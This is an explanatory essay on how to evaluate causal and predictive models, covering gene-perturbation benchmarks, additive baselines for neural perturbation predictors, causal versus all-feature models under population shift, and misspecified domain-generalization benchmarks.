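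Other evaluations followed the same plan. *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016) concludes that causal inference methods can help researchers choose future deletions better. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) tests a related method that tolerates hidden common causes, using five groups of deletions instead of three. According to *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), the competitors of invariant causal prediction were indistinguishable from random guessing on these data.

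### The deletions that nobody made

The split was sound, since no model learned from the deletion whose effects it had to predict, but the choice of genes to delete was a problem. Long and Ha (2021) point out in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* that Kemmeren's team chose "putative regulators", genes the team already believed to control others, rather than choosing genes at random.

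Suppose a method can find pairs of related genes but can't tell which gene in a pair is the cause. For 10 such pairs it lists both directions, so 10 of its 20 predictions are correct. If biologists have deleted only the 10 causal genes, an analyst can check only the 10 correct predictions, and the method appears to be 100% accurate instead of 50%.

Long and Ha found signs of this when they reran the methods. Invariant causal prediction got its top five checkable predictions right, and eight of its top ten. But it had usually ranked the reverse of each pair almost as highly, out of about 38 million possible predictions. These are the top five:

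| Deleted gene → affected gene | Rank | Rank of the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| YLL019C → YLL020C | 1 | 3 |
| YJL141C → YJL142C | 8 | 16 |
| YCL040W → YCL042W | 17 | 60 |
| YDR432W → YDR433W | 20.5 | 7 |
| YGR152C → YGR151C | 33 | 53 |

Nobody had deleted the second gene in any of these pairs, so the reverse predictions went unchecked. Long and Ha consider whether the two genes influence each other, but the method's guarantees don't generally cover such loops. They think it more likely that most of the reverse predictions would have failed.

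The gene names suggest another explanation. A yeast gene's systematic name gives its position on a chromosome, and in seven of the eight correct pairs the two genes are immediate or near neighbours. Neighbouring yeast genes sometimes overlap, so deleting one can directly damage the other. If that happened here, the deletions had real effects, and the reverse deletions might have too, but those effects would reveal little about which genes control which.

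### Checking both directions

Long and Ha's remedy is to score a prediction only if biologists deleted both genes in the pair. This leaves about 2.2 million of the 9.1 million checkable predictions. If a method ranks both directions of a pair highly, the test now scores both.

Only one of the top ten pairs from invariant causal prediction remains under this rule, and it was one of the two wrong ones. On the restricted set, all the methods did much worse, and invariant causal prediction came last. The causal Dantzig made only three more correct predictions than the Lasso, a linear regression that keeps just a few predictors (four in this case) and does not distinguish causes from effects. The restricted set is less biased, but some bias remains because it consists entirely of suspected regulators.

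Long and Ha also simulated data of about the same size, with 6,400 genes, 300 unaltered samples and 1,600 deletions. They used linear equations with no hidden common causes, which should suit the causal methods. In the version below, the target gene has one direct cause and one direct effect. The score is the share of 100 simulations in which a method ranked the true cause first, and the ranges cover networks of different densities.

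| Method | Cause closely tied to the target | Effect much more closely tied than the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lasso with its coefficients shuffled | 0.25–0.32 | 0.19–0.34 |
| Causal Dantzig | 0.70–0.85 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0.27–0.34 | 0.19–0.34 |

The Lasso picks the gene most strongly correlated with the target, so it is always right when that gene is a cause and always wrong when the correlation is misleading. The causal Dantzig does better than the Lasso when the correlation is misleading, but it is still wrong more than half the time. With two causes and two effects, it did worse on these misleading cases than the shuffled coefficients.

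The scores for invariant causal prediction are a little unfair. The method often returned no causes because the data did not contain enough information. That is the correct output in that situation, but Long and Ha replaced it with the shuffled Lasso coefficients. The simulations also never delete the target's own causes or effects, although those deletions would be the most informative. The results are stronger evidence that data of this size and kind may be too weak to identify causes than that the methods are wrong in principle.

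Later work on the yeast data has had mixed results. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) holds out each fifth of the samples in turn and finds that invariant causal prediction does best, but all the other methods also beat random guessing. The choice of deletions can inflate scores in an evaluation like this in the same way, unless the evaluation checks both directions.

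In *Causal Regularization*, Kania and Wit (2022) set a different task, predicting one gene's expression from that of ten others in held-out gene deletions. A method that compromises between ordinary regression and the causal Dantzig had lower error than the causal Dantzig in all 25 test groups. They did not compare it with ordinary regression, so it is unclear how much the causal part contributed.

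### Adding up single effects

Newer models are built to predict the expression of thousands of genes after a perturbation. GEARS is a neural network that uses graphs of known relations between genes, and scGPT is a foundation model pretrained on measurements from millions of cells. The GEARS paper reports that GEARS beat three alternatives on perturbations of unseen genes: an earlier neural network called CPA, a model that passes effects along an inferred gene network, and the assumption that nothing changes.

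Stronger baselines are easy to build. For a pair of genes A and B, an analyst can add up the effects of perturbing each one alone. With expression on a logarithmic scale, the prediction is

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

where y stands for the measured expression levels. If perturbing A raises some third gene by 1 and perturbing B raises it by 2, this additive baseline predicts a rise of 3. It contains no information about how A and B interact.

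Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with the additive baseline. The data came from a screen in which Norman and colleagues activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. The networks were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and were tested on the other half. Across five random splits of the pairs, every network had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

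The additive baseline can't predict interactions, cases where a pair's effect differs from the sum of its two single-gene effects. There were 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. None of the networks found them better than a "no change" baseline, which always predicts the expression of untreated cells. That baseline detects some interactions by accident, because its prediction is far below the sum when both single effects are large, and real pairs often fall short of the sum. The networks also mostly predicted that pairs would fall short of the sum, and rarely that they would exceed it.

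For single genes not perturbed in training, the simplest baseline predicts the average expression over all the training perturbations. None of the networks consistently beat this average or a small linear model. *Systema* finds, across ten datasets, that averages over perturbed cells perform about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. If many perturbations trigger the same general response, such as stress or slower growth, a model can score well on an unseen gene without learning anything specific to that gene.

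### Do the models learn interactions?

*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) repeated the test on the Norman screen and on a screen by Joung, Zhang and colleagues. The training data included each gene of every test pair perturbed alone, but never both together. The table gives the mean absolute error for most of the eight methods, over all genes and over the 20 genes that each pair affected most.

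| Method | Norman, all genes | Norman, top 20 | Joung–Zhang, all genes | Joung–Zhang, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive baseline | 0.0142 | 0.212 | 0.0190 | 0.283 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0118 | 0.231 | 0.0187 | 0.250 |
| CPA | 0.0175 | 0.340 | 0.0192 | 0.406 |
| Transformer | 0.0215 | 0.605 | 0.0201 | 0.405 |
| scGPT-based network | 0.0224 | 0.630 | 0.0209 | 0.406 |
| GEARS | 0.0336 | 0.289 | 0.0512 | 0.345 |

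Ridge regression had the lowest error over all genes on both screens. It learns one set of effects for each gene and adds the sets for the two genes in a pair, so it can't represent an interaction specific to one pair either. It probably beat the additive baseline because it learned from the training pairs that combined effects tend to be smaller than the sum of the two genes' separate effects.

The additive baseline's error on a pair equals the size of the real interaction. On the Norman screen, that error averaged 0.0142, while GEARS's predictions differed from the additive baseline's by an average of 0.0344. GEARS therefore predicted interactions that were, on average, more than twice as large as the real ones, and they were mostly wrong. Across all genes, it did worse than the additive baseline on all 75 test cases.

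Part of GEARS's error came from one of its graphs, which links genes whose expression rises and falls together, whatever the reason. Removing this graph lowered the error from 0.0336 to 0.0228, while removing a graph based on known gene functions raised it slightly. This fits the idea that GEARS treated correlated genes as if they influenced each other, though it still did worse than the sum without the correlation graph.

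Gao proposes using the difference between a model's prediction and the sum of the single-gene effects as a warning sign. For GEARS on the Norman screen, this difference ranked the test cases by error with a correlation of 0.98. A high correlation is expected when a model's predicted interactions are much larger than the real ones, because the difference and the error are then nearly the same quantity. The difference detected failures on the 20 most affected genes with an AUC of only 0.62.

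### Distant holdouts and conflicting scores

Experiments held out at random can be closely related to the training experiments. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared random holdouts with holdouts of the same size chosen to be distant from the training data. It tested nine models, including three simple baselines, with three random seeds each.

For one test, Mao and colleagues held out some of 170 cancer cell lines treated with three drugs. The models had seen all the drugs, but not in those lines. To find distant lines, they compared gene expression in untreated cells, so the outcomes they wanted to predict did not influence the split. For another test, they held out single genes from the Norman screen, choosing those whose proteins differed most from the ones in training. The table shows how average scores changed from random to distant holdouts, as a percentage of the random-holdout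 score.

| Held out | Overlap between the predicted and actual 50 most affected genes | Correlation between predicted and actual responses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines | 21% lower | 3% lower | Slightly lower |
| Single genes | 23% lower | 7% lower | About 10% lower |

The distant holdouts looked easier by squared error alone but clearly harder on the most affected genes.

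The shared response can keep the correlation high. Suppose that, across genes, the response common to all perturbations has a variance of 9 and the part specific to one perturbation has a variance of 1. A model that predicts only the common part then has a correlation of 0.95 with the true response. When Mao and colleagues held out blood donors instead of cell lines, all nine models had correlations above 0.9, but the models identified only about 35% of the 50 most affected genes.

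Squared error depends on the size of the responses, so if the distant genes happened to have weaker effects, every model would tend to have a lower error on them. Squared error also favors understated predictions when the direction of a response is uncertain. If a gene is 80% likely to rise by 1 unit and 20% likely to fall by 1, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is a rise of 0.6.

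Tests on unseen drugs showed both kinds of mistake. CPA and one of the baselines predicted the right direction for about 81% of the clearly affected genes, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the true size. A linear baseline got the overall size about right but predicted the right direction only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Mao and colleagues sorted the test cases for pairs of genes by how many of the two genes had appeared in training, alone or in another pair. Among the most strongly affected genes, the models predicted the wrong direction about 36% of the time when neither gene had appeared, 29% when one had and 23% when both had. The models therefore learned something about individual genes that carries over to new pairs. But even when both genes had appeared, no model's average overlap with the 50 most affected genes reached 20%.

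### Choosing the experiments, baselines and scores

Before interpreting a score, an analyst should find out why the experimenters chose these interventions and whether they discarded any. *Virtual cells*, a review, notes that researchers often filter out weak or failed perturbations, which can teach models to predict an effect for every intervention. The yeast data have a similar bias, since the missing experiments were the ones most likely to show no effect. If the question is which gene controls which, the test set needs experiments that perturb the suspected effects as well as the suspected causes.

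The baseline should match the holdout. For unseen single genes, a suitable baseline is the average effect of the training perturbations. For unseen pairs of genes that were each perturbed alone in training, it is the sum of the two single-gene effects. For a known drug in a new cell line, it can be the drug's average effect in the training lines. Beating a baseline that predicts no change shows very little. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suspect that the linear model in scGPT's original comparison predicted no change for every unseen perturbation.

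The score should match the intended use. A laboratory that will follow up 50 genes needs the overlap, while one looking for a drug that reverses a disease's effects on expression needs the directions. Dividing each squared error by the error of the "no change" baseline on the same holdout makes errors easier to compare between holdouts, because it removes the advantage of holdouts with weak responses.

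The training objective matters too. Mao and colleagues trained one network, PRNet, to match either individual expression values or their overall distribution. Matching the distribution raised the share of correct directions from 79% to 88%, but lowered the overlap with the 50 most affected genes from 14% to 4%. If two architectures are trained on different objectives, a difference in their results may therefore be due only to the objectives.

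### The case for the larger models

Some results favour the neural networks. In Gao's study, CPA had a smaller error than the additive baseline on 29 of the 44 Joung–Zhang pairs, although its average error was slightly higher. GEARS did better than the other types of neural network on the 20 most affected genes, despite its poor score over all genes. In VCBench's combined ranking for unseen cell lines and donors, CPA and another neural network, BioLORD, ranked above the linear baseline.

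Yan and Bian (2026), in *Learning Perturbation-Specific Representations through Conditional Energy Prior for Cellular Response Prediction*, may have found one reason for the weak results. When they tried to identify the perturbation from existing models' internal representations of cells, they succeeded less than half the time on three datasets. Their own model makes these representations more specific to the perturbation. It had the best results of the models they compared on the 50, 100 and 200 most affected genes.

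*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, another review, cites several recent benchmarks in which foundation models do better on certain scores, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The comparisons by Ahlmann-Eltze, Gao and Mao also leave out some newer networks, such as State and CellFlow, so their results don't apply to every current model.

The clearest improvement in the 2025 comparison came from perturbation data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave their small linear model a description of each perturbation learned from another screen. For two of the three test datasets, that screen used a different cell line. This version consistently beat all the other models, including the neural networks. Descriptions of genes that foundation models had learned from millions of mostly unperturbed cells helped only a little. This suggests that data from perturbed cells are more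 useful for this task than a much larger amount of data from unperturbed cells. It doesn't show that the linear model learned how genes control each other, because the other screen may already have included the same perturbation.

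## Holding out whole populations, with causal features against all features

Most analysts can't intervene on their variables, but many have data on the same variables from several populations, such as patients at different hospitals or households in different states. They can train a model on some populations and hold out another for testing, which is a split on an environment label. In 16 real prediction tasks, a model restricted to the direct causes of the target never beat a model that used every variable on such a test, although researchers in causal machine learning have long expected the restricted model to do best.

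### Why causes should transfer best

If free umbrellas raise the umbrella count by *a* units, a linear model that gives umbrellas a weight of 0.5 predicts 0.5*a* too much rain, so its squared error grows without limit as *a* increases. A wrong weight on a cause is just as risky. If the cause's true effect is 1 and the model uses 1.2, raising the cause by *a* adds an error of 0.2*a*. Only one linear model has a bounded error however far the other variables move. It gives every direct cause its true effect and everything else a weight of zero. In symbols,

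θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here θ is a model's list of weights, f_θ(X) its prediction and ℓ the loss. Q ranges over every population that interventions on the features could produce, and sup picks out the worst of them.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out what an analyst has to assume to apply this result to a new population:

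- The recorded features include every direct cause of the target.
- The target's own mechanism is the same in both populations.
- The populations differ through interventions on the features, which may be arbitrarily large.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee concerns the worst possible population. Another model may do better in the population that the analyst actually has. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms:

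- X₁ := noise, and X₂ := noise
- Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ := Y + noise
- X₄ := Y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃ have an added term *t*, while those for Y and X₄ stay the same. The table gives the mean squared error in the new population, derived from these equations, for models trained on plenty of data from the old one.

| Predictors | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 |
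|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause (X₁) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom (X₄) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with both causes has the same error at every *t*, as the worst-case argument requires. But the model with all four features has a lower error until *t* reaches 2.45, which is more than the standard deviation of X₃ in the old population. An analyst who knew that the mechanism of X₄ was stable could predict better than the model with both causes at any *t*.

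The model with one cause has the highest error throughout because the cause it omits, X₂, has shifted. A model that uses only some of the causes can therefore transfer much worse than one that mixes causes with unstable symptoms.

### Sixteen tasks with real populations

Nastl and Hardt asked whether the assumptions are realistic for ordinary tabular data. They used 14 tasks from TableShift, a benchmark for changes between populations, and two from other surveys. The tasks include predicting diabetes, income, unemployment, voting, sepsis and death in hospital. Each dataset is already divided into populations. The diabetes dataset, for example, is divided by the race people reported in a health survey.

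For each task, they sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. The *arguably causal* set also includes features that affect the target but may be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the target. They called a feature *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the target.

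In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also raise a person's weight. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes increases the risk of each. The sets differ greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
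|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

They trained many kinds of model on each feature set, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to cope with changing populations. For each method and feature set, they ran 50 trials with different settings and chose the settings by accuracy on validation rows from the training populations. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. They scored each feature set by the best accuracy that any of its selected models reached in the new population. This makes the scores slightly optimistic for every feature set.

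| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features had the highest accuracy in both the old and new populations | 16 of 16 |
| The arguably causal set beat the causal set in both | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features often gave little more than the commoner answer | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| The fall was indistinguishable between all features and the arguably causal set | 15 of 16 |
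| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new population | 5 of 5 |

The top two results hold only to within the margin of error, so some of the wins may be ties. For diabetes, all the plotted models are within about a percentage point of each other in accuracy on the held-out population, including one that always predicts the more common answer. That model's accuracy also fell by four to five points between the populations, as it would if diabetes were more common in the held-out one. A fall in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model's rule transfers. In the task of predicting death in hospital, accuracy fell least with the causal features, but only because the model using them always predicted the more common answer.

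Comparing all features with the causal set is a somewhat unfair test of causal features, because the causal sets are so small. Five features out of 7,491 are unlikely to include every direct cause of death in hospital, and the table for the skin-cancer example shows how much harm a missing cause can do. The arguably causal sets are a better test, since they were meant to cover all the causes in the data. Restricting a model to them gave no measurable protection against the change of population in 15 of the 16 tasks, and it never raised accuracy.

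The result for anti-causal features is the hardest to reconcile with the simple causal account. On their own, these features did no better than the constant model in the training populations, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new population. Yet adding them to the causal features helped in all five tasks. A variable can therefore be useless or harmful alone and still make the other variables more informative.

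### Checks on the result

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to test whether mislabelled features could explain the result. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. They also repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy. None of these checks changed the conclusion.

The one exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Some subsets of the features did better in the new population than the full set, and all of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal features either. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it. The relative difficulty of the skills may differ between groups of students, which would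 mean that the target's mechanism changed.

Special causal methods didn't help. Five of these methods, including Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation, were run on the eight tasks that had enough training populations. They generally scored between ordinary models trained on the causal set and ordinary models trained on the arguably causal set.

Algorithms that search for causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. PC, a standard algorithm that infers a graph from independences, found causes in four of 14 tasks. It listed the number of weeks worked in the past year among the causes of unemployment, though this is surely a consequence.

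### Mild shifts and changed mechanisms

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in tables like these, and their simulations support one reason. When they generated data from a known causal model, the causal features had the best accuracy in the new population only after a strong shift. The skin-cancer example has the same pattern. If most real populations differ only mildly, the information a symptom carries outweighs the risk that its mechanism has changed.

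They also suggest a simple case in which using every feature is right. Suppose one population is a reweighted version of another, with more old people and fewer smokers, for example, and the weights depend only on the recorded features. People with the same recorded features then have the same chance of diabetes in both populations, so the most accurate rule in one is also the most accurate in the other, whether or not its features are causes. The earlier case of cutting on a column that the model uses is similar, because the relation to the target also stays the same.

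The assumption that the target's mechanism stays the same may also fail. Nastl and Hardt cite research finding that smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. A model that had learned the true effect in Tennessee would overestimate it in California. Social scientists expect this sort of variation and have less reason than machine-learning researchers to assume that a causal effect is universal.

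### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both a feature and the target. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that changes in hidden confounders explain why models that use all features transfer so well. If the confounder has a different distribution in the new population, the distributions of the features and the target, and the relation between them, can all change at once. The relation stays the same for any given value of the confounder, but the model can't use that value because nobody recorded it.

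A small example shows why features that are not causes would then help. Suppose a household's wealth affects both its income and its food spending, and nobody recorded wealth:

- wealth := noise
- income := wealth + noise
- food spending := income + wealth + noise
- cars := wealth + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. Cars do not affect food spending, but they are a proxy for wealth. An analyst trains linear models in one region and tests them in another where average wealth is 3 units higher.

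| Predictors of food spending | Error in the old region | Error in the new region |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Income and cars | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Income and wealth (if someone had recorded it) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding cars lowers the error in both regions and narrows the gap between them from 2.25 to 1.00. This matches what Nastl and Hardt found in many of their tasks. The worst-case argument doesn't apply to the income model because its features omit wealth, which is a direct cause.

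Reddy and colleagues show a more extreme case with simulated data. Within each environment, the target rises with a feature X, but the confounder's average differs so much between environments that the target falls with X in the pooled data, an example of Simpson's paradox. A linear regression on X learned a slope with the wrong sign, and three methods designed for changing environments, including invariant risk minimisation, behaved similarly.

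The regression got the direction right when it was given summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean and quantiles. An analyst can compute these for a new population without any outcome data, if there are enough rows. Adding a recorded proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

From this, Reddy and colleagues conclude that invariant relations are not enough and that a model also needs to learn relations specific to each environment. They prove a version of this claim and report supporting experiments. Hidden confounding appeared to be common in real tabular benchmarks, and models that learned more environment-specific relations tended to be more accurate in both old and new populations.

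A shift in a hidden confounder is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to distinguish from a changed target mechanism, as with class sizes, because both alter the relation between features and target and leave similar traces in the data. Reweighting is easier to distinguish. If a model trained on the old population does as well in the new one as a model trained there on plenty of data, the relation probably hasn't changed much, and there is no need to suppose that a hidden confounder shifted.

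### How large the gap must be

An analyst often has a few labelled cases from the new population and can use them to choose between a causal model and a model with all features. Kostin and colleagues work out when this choice is possible. In their setting, the analyst trains one linear model for each candidate set of features, using plenty of data from the old populations. Causal knowledge shortens the list of candidates. If *n* is the number of labelled cases from the new population, |I| the number of candidates, and Δ the gap in mean squared error there between the best candidate and the next best, the cases are enough when

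Δ ≳ log |I| / *n*

where ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". In words, the gap between the models must be larger than the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the number of labelled cases. The result also needs a best candidate that is close to the best possible linear model, feature distributions that are not too different, and a minimum number of labelled cases, roughly proportional to the number of features.

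The paper also proves that no method can do fundamentally better. Suppose there are two candidates, unlimited data from the old population, and *n* is below a constant divided by Δ. Then for any method, there are populations in which its error has a fixed chance of exceeding the best possible by at least Δ/8. The same limit applies to an analyst who uses a small held-out population to decide which of two models transfers better.

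In the skin-cancer example, the gap between the model that uses all features and the one that uses both causes and the stable symptom depends on *t*. Ignoring constants and the minimum, 1/Δ is about 18 cases at *t* = 1, 150 at *t* = 1.2 and just over one at *t* = 3. The models are hardest to tell apart near *t* = 1.22, where their errors are equal. Choosing the wrong model there adds almost no error, so causal knowledge is hard to use mainly when it would help little.

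The obvious method, choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases, is less efficient. In general, it needs a gap of order √(log |I| / *n*). With eight candidates and 100 cases, that is about 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the better rate. Kostin and colleagues reach the better rate as follows:

1. Divide the labelled cases into two halves.
2. Fit a new model to the first half alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than sampling error would explain. If no candidate is left, use the new model.
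3. Use the second half to form a weighted average of the remaining candidates.
4. Discard the candidates that are far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

The second step protects against using an old model that is worse than starting again with the new data.

They tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device that has a known causal graph and contains a lamp, polarisers and sensors. The models had to predict one sensor's reading under a new intervention that caused a strong shift. The training data came from three settings of the device, with 10,000 rows each. The model with all features had the highest error. The model restricted to the features that invariant causal prediction identified did better, and the new procedure had a low error even with few labelled cases.

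Causal restriction helped on this real dataset, though it helped on none of the 16 tables. The difference fits the theory, because the experimenters made a large change to a known part of the system. For the same reason, the result is weaker evidence about hospitals or states, where no one controls the size of the shift.

A test on gene expression was less informative about causes. With hidden influences from many other genes, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of predictors. Kostin and colleagues therefore used all 512 subsets of nine genes as candidates, which amounts to having no causal knowledge. They scored the results on only 62 held-out cells. Any success in this test would show that a few labelled cases from the new population are useful, not that knowing the causal graph is.

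### Benchmarks that never reverse the shortcut

Causal methods first gave disappointing results on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each with several populations. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods. One response is that such datasets couldn't have shown an advantage for a causal model, because the shortcut still works in the held-out population.

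Suppose an object's shape gives the right label for 75% of pictures in every population, while its colour gives the right label for 90% in training. If the errors of the two cues are independent given the label, the most accurate rule in training follows colour whenever they disagree. Testing on a new population can favour the shape rule only if colour's accuracy there is below 75%. The colour rule is still more accurate than the shape rule if colour is right 80% of the time, but it is less accurate at 60% and much less accurate at 10%.

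The same arithmetic applies to a collection of models that rely on colour to different degrees, where those that rely on it more are more accurate in training. If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in the new population, these models are more accurate there too, so the two accuracies rise together. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". If colour predicts the label correctly 60% of the time, the models that did best in training do worst in the new population.

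Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they call these benchmarks misspecified, meaning that the benchmarks don't test what their makers intended. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition that matches the colour example: the non-causal link must reverse in the new population or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

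*OoD Bench* (2022) separates two kinds of shift that benchmarks often mix. In a diversity shift, each population looks distinct. In a correlation shift, the link between a cue and the label changes across populations. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit goes with one label in some populations and with the other label elsewhere. Most earlier research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift, on which a method can do well without having learned to ignore a misleading cue.

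The choice of training populations matters as much as the choice of test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on Colored MNIST populations with the usual link between color and label but poorly on one where the link was strongly reversed. Adding another training population with the usual link hardly helped, but adding one with a reversed link made accuracy much more similar across populations. An ordinary method can therefore learn that a cue is unreliable if the cue fails in some of the training data.

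This objection weakens the 16 tables as a test of whether a model has learned the mechanism, but it leaves their practical lesson intact. If researchers accepted only benchmarks on which the shortcut fails, models without the shortcut would win almost by definition. Nastl and Hardt used natural populations that people care about, and the shortcuts in them mostly kept working. But some links were unstable, since the anti-causal features alone sometimes failed badly in the new population.

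### When the line itself misleads

A split can also lack accuracy on the line without being a good causal test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* finds that noisy data combined with nuisance features can make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. An analyst who sees this pattern should check label quality before attributing it to a shortcut.

In experiments with added label noise, *Understanding Domain Generalization* found no clear evidence that methods designed to find invariant relations did better in general. It did confirm that several of these methods are, in theory, less prone to memorising wrong labels, which might be expected to help them.

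An average over a whole population can also hide a reversal. Suppose colour is right for 95% of pictures in four fifths of the new population and for 10% in the rest. The colour rule is then right for 78% of pictures overall and beats the shape rule by three points, despite failing on most of the smaller group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to search for such groups in widely used benchmarks. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test data, where models with higher accuracy in training had lower accuracy in the new population.

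MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that improved overall but got worse for patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. A search for such reversals will find some by chance, so the analyst should confirm them on models not used in the search.

A dataset that looks like a new population may still share the training data's shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared results on new question-answering datasets with direct tests for known shortcuts in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025). The datasets varied greatly in how well they revealed reliance on shortcuts, and some were less informative than an ordinary test on data like the training set. This was partly because the same shortcuts worked in both the training data and the new data.

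### What a fair population split needs

To test both kinds of model fairly, the analyst should look for populations with a difference that is known to affect the suspected symptom but not the target's mechanism. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt point to a hospital's change of record system, where earlier research suggests that causal methods help to predict deaths. A new record system can change how staff record a measurement without changing why patients die.

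The analyst then needs to check that the link between the symptom and the target changed in the held-out population. They can measure how well the symptom predicts the target in a separate part of that population and compare the result with the training populations. If the link is nearly as strong as in training, the split can't expose a model that relies on it. To test the other assumption, the analyst can fit the relation between the causes and the target separately in each population. If the fits clearly differ where the data overlap, either the target's mechanism has changed or a cause is missing, and the worst-case argument no longer supports the causal model.

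The comparison should also control for the number of features. A model given 5 causes and a model given 7,491 features differ in how much information they have, as well as in whether their features are causal. The analyst can find a set of non-causal features that gives the same accuracy as the causes in the training populations, then test which set transfers better. If the causes alone can't beat a model that always predicts the more common answer, the task is unsuitable for this comparison.

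A model trained on part of the held-out population can serve as the positive control. The tuning rules are the same as for comparing graphs. A general claim about causal features needs several held-out populations, and the results should include the scores for each population, and for important groups within it, as well as the average.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case that would suit such a test. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. The held-out population could be patients at a clinic that takes its X-rays before any treatment. Collapsed lungs look the same in those X-rays, but there is no tube, so a model that relies on the tube would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis.
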